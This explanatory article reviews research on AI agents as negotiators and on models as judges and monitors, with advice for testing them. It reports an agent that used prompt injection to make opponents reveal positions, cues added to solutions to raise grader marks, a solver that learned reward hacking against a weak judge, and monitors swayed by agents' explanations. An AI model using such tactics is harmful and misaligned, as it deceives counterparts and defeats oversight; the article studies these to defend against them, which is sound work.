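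The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make opponents reveal their positions. Vaccaro and colleagues also had agents rate their satisfaction with each negotiation, and this agent ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure. The overall winner planned its limits and strategy before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

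### A market with real goods

Companies already use automated negotiators. Walmart began using one to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022. Few public results involve real money, but one exception is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees, who then exchanged the goods.

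All the agents in that market used Claude Opus 4.5. To compare models, Anthropic ran two more markets with the same people and goods, in which about half the agents used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody exchanged goods in these two markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

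The owners rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. User complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal that an agent bargains badly.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This seems to conflict with the benefits of dominance in the competition, but a few hundred deals between colleagues could easily be too small a sample to detect an effect that shows up in 120,000 negotiations.

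### Tests that separate persuading from resisting

Zhang and colleagues' simulated opponent gives the clearest measure of resistance. It chose its price before its wording, and its decisions depended on the agents' offers rather than their arguments. In some versions its tone reflected its bargaining stance, which should have helped the agents, while in others its tone revealed little about it.

All 13 models did worse when the wording was more expressive, losing between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents handling pressure badly and conceding too much to friendly opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, which got the best prices overall, tied with Grok 4.20 for the largest loss. An agent can therefore bargain well and still be sensitive to the other side's tone.

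The same opponent can't be used to measure persuasion by argument, because nothing an agent writes can change its decisions. A test of persuasion would fix the agent's offers and vary only its messages, with other models or people as opponents. If better-written messages led opponents to accept higher prices, the increase would measure persuasive skill. None of these negotiation studies ran such a test. Sakhawat and Sadab's lottery game comes closer, because only one player in each conversation had money to lose.

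### What a deployer should measure

A company that plans to use a negotiating agent should test it as both buyer and seller, against people and several models, including the strongest available. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), some people who haggled with a model over a car tricked it into accepting any price they liked, while others couldn't get a good price.

These measurements cover different weaknesses:

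- The average gain over all negotiations, counting failed ones as zero. An average over completed deals flatters an agent that walks away too often.
- The rate at which the agent breaks its limit when no good deal exists.
- The change in the final price when the opponent makes the same offers in friendly, neutral and threatening language.
- How often the agent reveals its budget or deadline.
- The agent's results compared with those of a simple program that concedes a fixed share each round.

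Models should be compared as negotiators under the same market conditions. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that buyer agents did worse against a seller with a monopoly, whichever model they used. A poor price against a monopolist may therefore be weak evidence of how well the agent negotiates.

Hard price caps, sellers' minimum prices, daily spending limits and the list of accounts the agent may pay all belong in the payment system, where no argument can change them. But a cap doesn't guarantee a good price. In the invented example, a buyer with a cap of 100 could still pay 99 and keep only 1 of the 40 units of surplus.

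It may also help to keep the real limit out of the agent's prompt. An agent that knows only a lower target can't reveal the true budget, and it has less reason to settle early because it doesn't know there is money to spare. If the other side won't go that low, the agent can ask its owner or a separate program for approval to pay more. Giving the agent a market price may help too. When Zhang and colleagues used real products with a public reference price, the opponent's wording did less harm to all 11 models they tested.

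Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but lost some of the surplus. The researchers blame a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

In the strictest arrangement, a fixed program sets every price and the language model only writes the messages, as in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026). An opponent can't talk such an agent into a lower price but might still get the model to promise faster delivery or a refund, so the program should control those terms too.

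## Models as judges and monitors

A language model can act as a *judge*, grading answers or ruling between two sides, or as a *monitor*, checking another model's actions and flagging harmful ones. Both jobs require little persuasive skill, but the model must resist bad arguments and accept good ones, often from someone who wants a favourable verdict. A developer might pick the most capable model, assuming it will be the hardest to fool.

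### Graders and persuasive cues

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested 14 LLM judges. They had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and each judge marked the solutions from 0 to 5. The researchers then added to each solution one of seven kinds of sentence unrelated to the mathematics. Three were claims that the judge had approved similar work before, that most people agreed, or that an expert had checked the solution. The other four were flattery, a request to reward effort, an appeal to pity, and a statement that a logical model would naturally agree.

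The cues raised average marks by up to 8%. For example, GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Appealing to the judge's past decisions worked best, and appealing to pity worked worst. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some cues. Asking it to reason before marking tended to make the bias worse, because the judge used the persuasive sentence in its reasoning.

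The cues misled the larger Llama-3.1-70B more often than Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand persuasive language better and so respond to it more.

The study counted any rise in a judge's average mark as a success, however small, which makes GPT-4o look easier to sway than it was. Its marks rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of cue and benchmark and fell in the other 28, with an average change of about −0.7%. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, marks rose in 40 of the 42 combinations for the 14-billion-parameter model and in 30 for the 72-billion-parameter one. The results show that a larger judge can still be swayed, but not that size generally makes judges easier to sway.

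The models' failure to notice errors was a bigger problem than their response to the cues. With no cue, GPT-3.5 gave the faulty solutions an average of 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.0. That 1.1-point gap is more than three times the largest effect of any single cue on either model.

### Why larger models can resist in dialogue but not in grading

These results are compatible with the finding that larger models usually hold on to right answers better in dialogue. De Marez and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models resist mainly because they strongly prefer the true answer to begin with. A grader may have no strong preference between a 3 and a 4 for a partly sound solution, so a little persuasion can change the mark.

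The cues also contained no mathematical claims. A model that knows arithmetic can reject a false sum, but that knowledge doesn't help it determine whether an expert really checked the solution. And dialogue tests usually count only complete changes of answer, whereas an average mark can show a shift of a few hundredths of a point.

### Ordinary explanations sway newer judges too

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested newer models on a related task. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation. The table shows how often some of the judges rejected wrong and right answers, with and without an ordinary explanation:

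| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With explanation | Right answers rejected, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
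| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | 60.7% | 23.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, judges were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques did no more damage than ordinary ones, so a judge can be misled even when nobody is trying to persuade it. Across 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not correlate with how much it reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers.

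Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general readiness to accept. Let W be the share of wrong answers it rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve:

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

acceptance threshold = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

The average rates in the table give a discrimination of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, a small change. The threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges accept answers much more readily. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

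The larger Qwen judges changed their verdicts less than the smallest when shown explanations, but this comparison makes them look better than they are. Without explanations, the 2-billion-parameter model rejected almost as many right answers as wrong ones, so it could already barely tell them apart. With explanations, it rejected slightly more of the wrong answers than the 32-billion-parameter model did.

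Knowing the correct answer only partly protected judges from persuasion. Cai and colleagues also used easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate fell by 7 points, even though it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly on its own.

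Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient on the main questions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on those questions, getting 74% right compared with 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it rejected only 33% of wrong answers when they came with explanations, about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, so a developer who chose between the two on accuracy would have picked the worse judge.

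### Two advocates before a model

These judges heard only one side, whereas *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* examines model judges that hear both, as a court does. Suttle and Lillis used 15 disputed appeals, with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as advocates. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and decided who should win.

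Each advocate argued for either party at random, so if advocacy made no difference, each would win about half its cases. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured the judge's persuadability as:

|wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far A's win rate lies above 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the result ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average. Each judge saw each pair about 100 times in each version of the experiment. With that many trials, the more successful advocate would win about 54% of the time even if the judge tossed a coin, so the lowest results show only a small effect of advocacy.

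The table compares that win rate with the results of two other tests. In one, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the one-sided test described earlier, a judge read an argument against its first ruling in a new conversation.

| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Rulings changed by swapping the order | Rulings changed by a one-sided argument |
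|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 22% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

Swapping the order of the arguments changed more than half of GPT-5-nano's rulings, and the model gave way to most one-sided arguments, although its win rate alone makes it look like the most independent judge. Suttle and Lillis explain that a judge has to recognise the better of two arguments before that argument can sway it. A judge that can't tell them apart will give each advocate about half the cases. The large models at the top of the table were also hard to sway with a one-sided argument, so their low scores more probably reflect their own views.

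Models seem to defer less when they hear both sides, because there is no single user to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed its ruling when someone replied with an argument against it, but when it heard two advocates, how well they argued had little effect on its ruling.

It is less clear whether the model judges responded to the legal quality of the arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments by different advocates. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither put GPT-4o last, as the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so they provide a weak standard. As judges, all four Qwen set-ups tended to side with the advocate who made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the one who made fewer.

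### When persuasive advocates help a judge

The appeals had no agreed right answer, so the legal experiment can't show whether better advocacy led to better rulings. Debate research uses questions with known answers. Researchers hope that when two skilled debaters argue opposite sides, each will expose the other's mistakes, and the one defending the truth will have the easier job.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence for this. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%.

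Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when they heard two of these debaters, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser made more persuasive in the same way. Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their persuasive skill.

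The conditions favoured the truth because debaters could quote the story and a program marked which quotations were genuine, giving the judge some facts it could trust. Elsewhere the truth may have less of an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped people. When human listeners were unsure of their first answer, models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. The truth's advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

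### What later debate studies found

When the judge can already see everything the debaters see, debate helps less reliably. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with coding problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's verdicts were better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers.

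Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

The judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and benefited from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems and did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from five pairings across two kinds of task. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than later rounds.

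Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's verdict and confidence before the debate as well as after it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows the accuracy of people and of four model judges that had no special instructions about what to believe:

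| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and after the debate they were still less accurate than most of the models had been before it. Gemma's result is the clearest warning against measuring only final accuracy. A developer who did so would conclude that the model had no knowledge of these topics, but it had given many right answers before the debate led it to abandon them.

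Using several model judges together didn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that gave some copies true background beliefs and others false ones. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%, while independent voting did not lower it. A judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge that alone held a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where lone correct judges abandoned their answer 11% of the time and lone incorrect judges 28%.

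Debate may also help a judge that supplies the reward for training another model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. When the judge saw only the solver's output, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge approved. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. But the critic needed a word limit, because in early trials it won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

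Weak judges may do better when their advisers conflict less. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers settle their differences step by step instead of debating. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered the stronger judges' accuracy.

### How to test a judge or monitor

A high benchmark score is a reason to consider a model as a judge, since a model can't correct errors it doesn't notice. But neither the score nor the model's confidence shows how it will respond to arguments. In the sarcasm and commonsense tests, the listeners that gave the most consistent answers tended to be easier to persuade. In Carro and colleagues' panels, lone judges were more confident when they had the right answer than when they had a wrong one, but this did not stop them from giving way when they were right.

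The most useful test uses cases with known answers and records the judge's verdict before and after it reads any arguments or explanations. The two error rates are how often the judge drops a right verdict and how often it keeps a wrong one despite a good argument. Whether arguments help overall depends on both rates and on how often the judge was right at first.

Tests of how easily a judge model is persuaded should hide its first verdict when it rules again, unless the model will also see that verdict in deployment. Seeing the first verdict made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much easier to persuade and some other models harder to persuade, so showing it changes what the test measures.

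For a monitor, missing a harmful action can be much worse than blocking a harmless one, but overall accuracy counts the two errors equally. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that sees only the actions blocks 8 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones, so it makes 52 errors. When it also reads the agent's explanations, it blocks 6 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, so it makes 24 errors. Its accuracy rises from 94.8% to 97.6%, but it lets through four harmful actions instead of two.

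None of the experiments described here followed a monitor through a long task, so the advice for monitors is partly extrapolation. But a monitor that reads an agent's account of its own actions is in much the same position as a judge hearing a single adviser, and in that setting greater persuasive skill made verdicts worse. It therefore makes sense for the monitor to assess an action before it reads the agent's reasons, and for any switch from "block" to "allow" to get further review.

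Several other precautions are cheap:

- Present the two sides in both orders, and treat the case as undecided if the verdict changes.
- Include right answers with weak explanations and wrong answers with good ones. A test that uses only wrong answers, as Hwang and colleagues' did, can't detect a judge that marks down everything.
- Before adding a critic, check that it recognises errors better than the judge does, and that the judge still checks the work itself when the critic is present.
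- If several models judge the same case, collect their votes independently and use different models.
- Test any protective instruction on the model that will use it. Telling judges to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 23 points in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but lowered another model's by 1 point.

If people can argue with a judge after its verdict, the judge should also be tested on how it responds to rebuttals. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used both formal rebuttals containing another model's full reasoning and casual ones such as "Are you sure?". A grading system that lets students appeal will receive both kinds. The safest arrangement is to present the work and the objection side by side in a new conversation for each appeal, where the model has no earlier verdict to keep or reverse.
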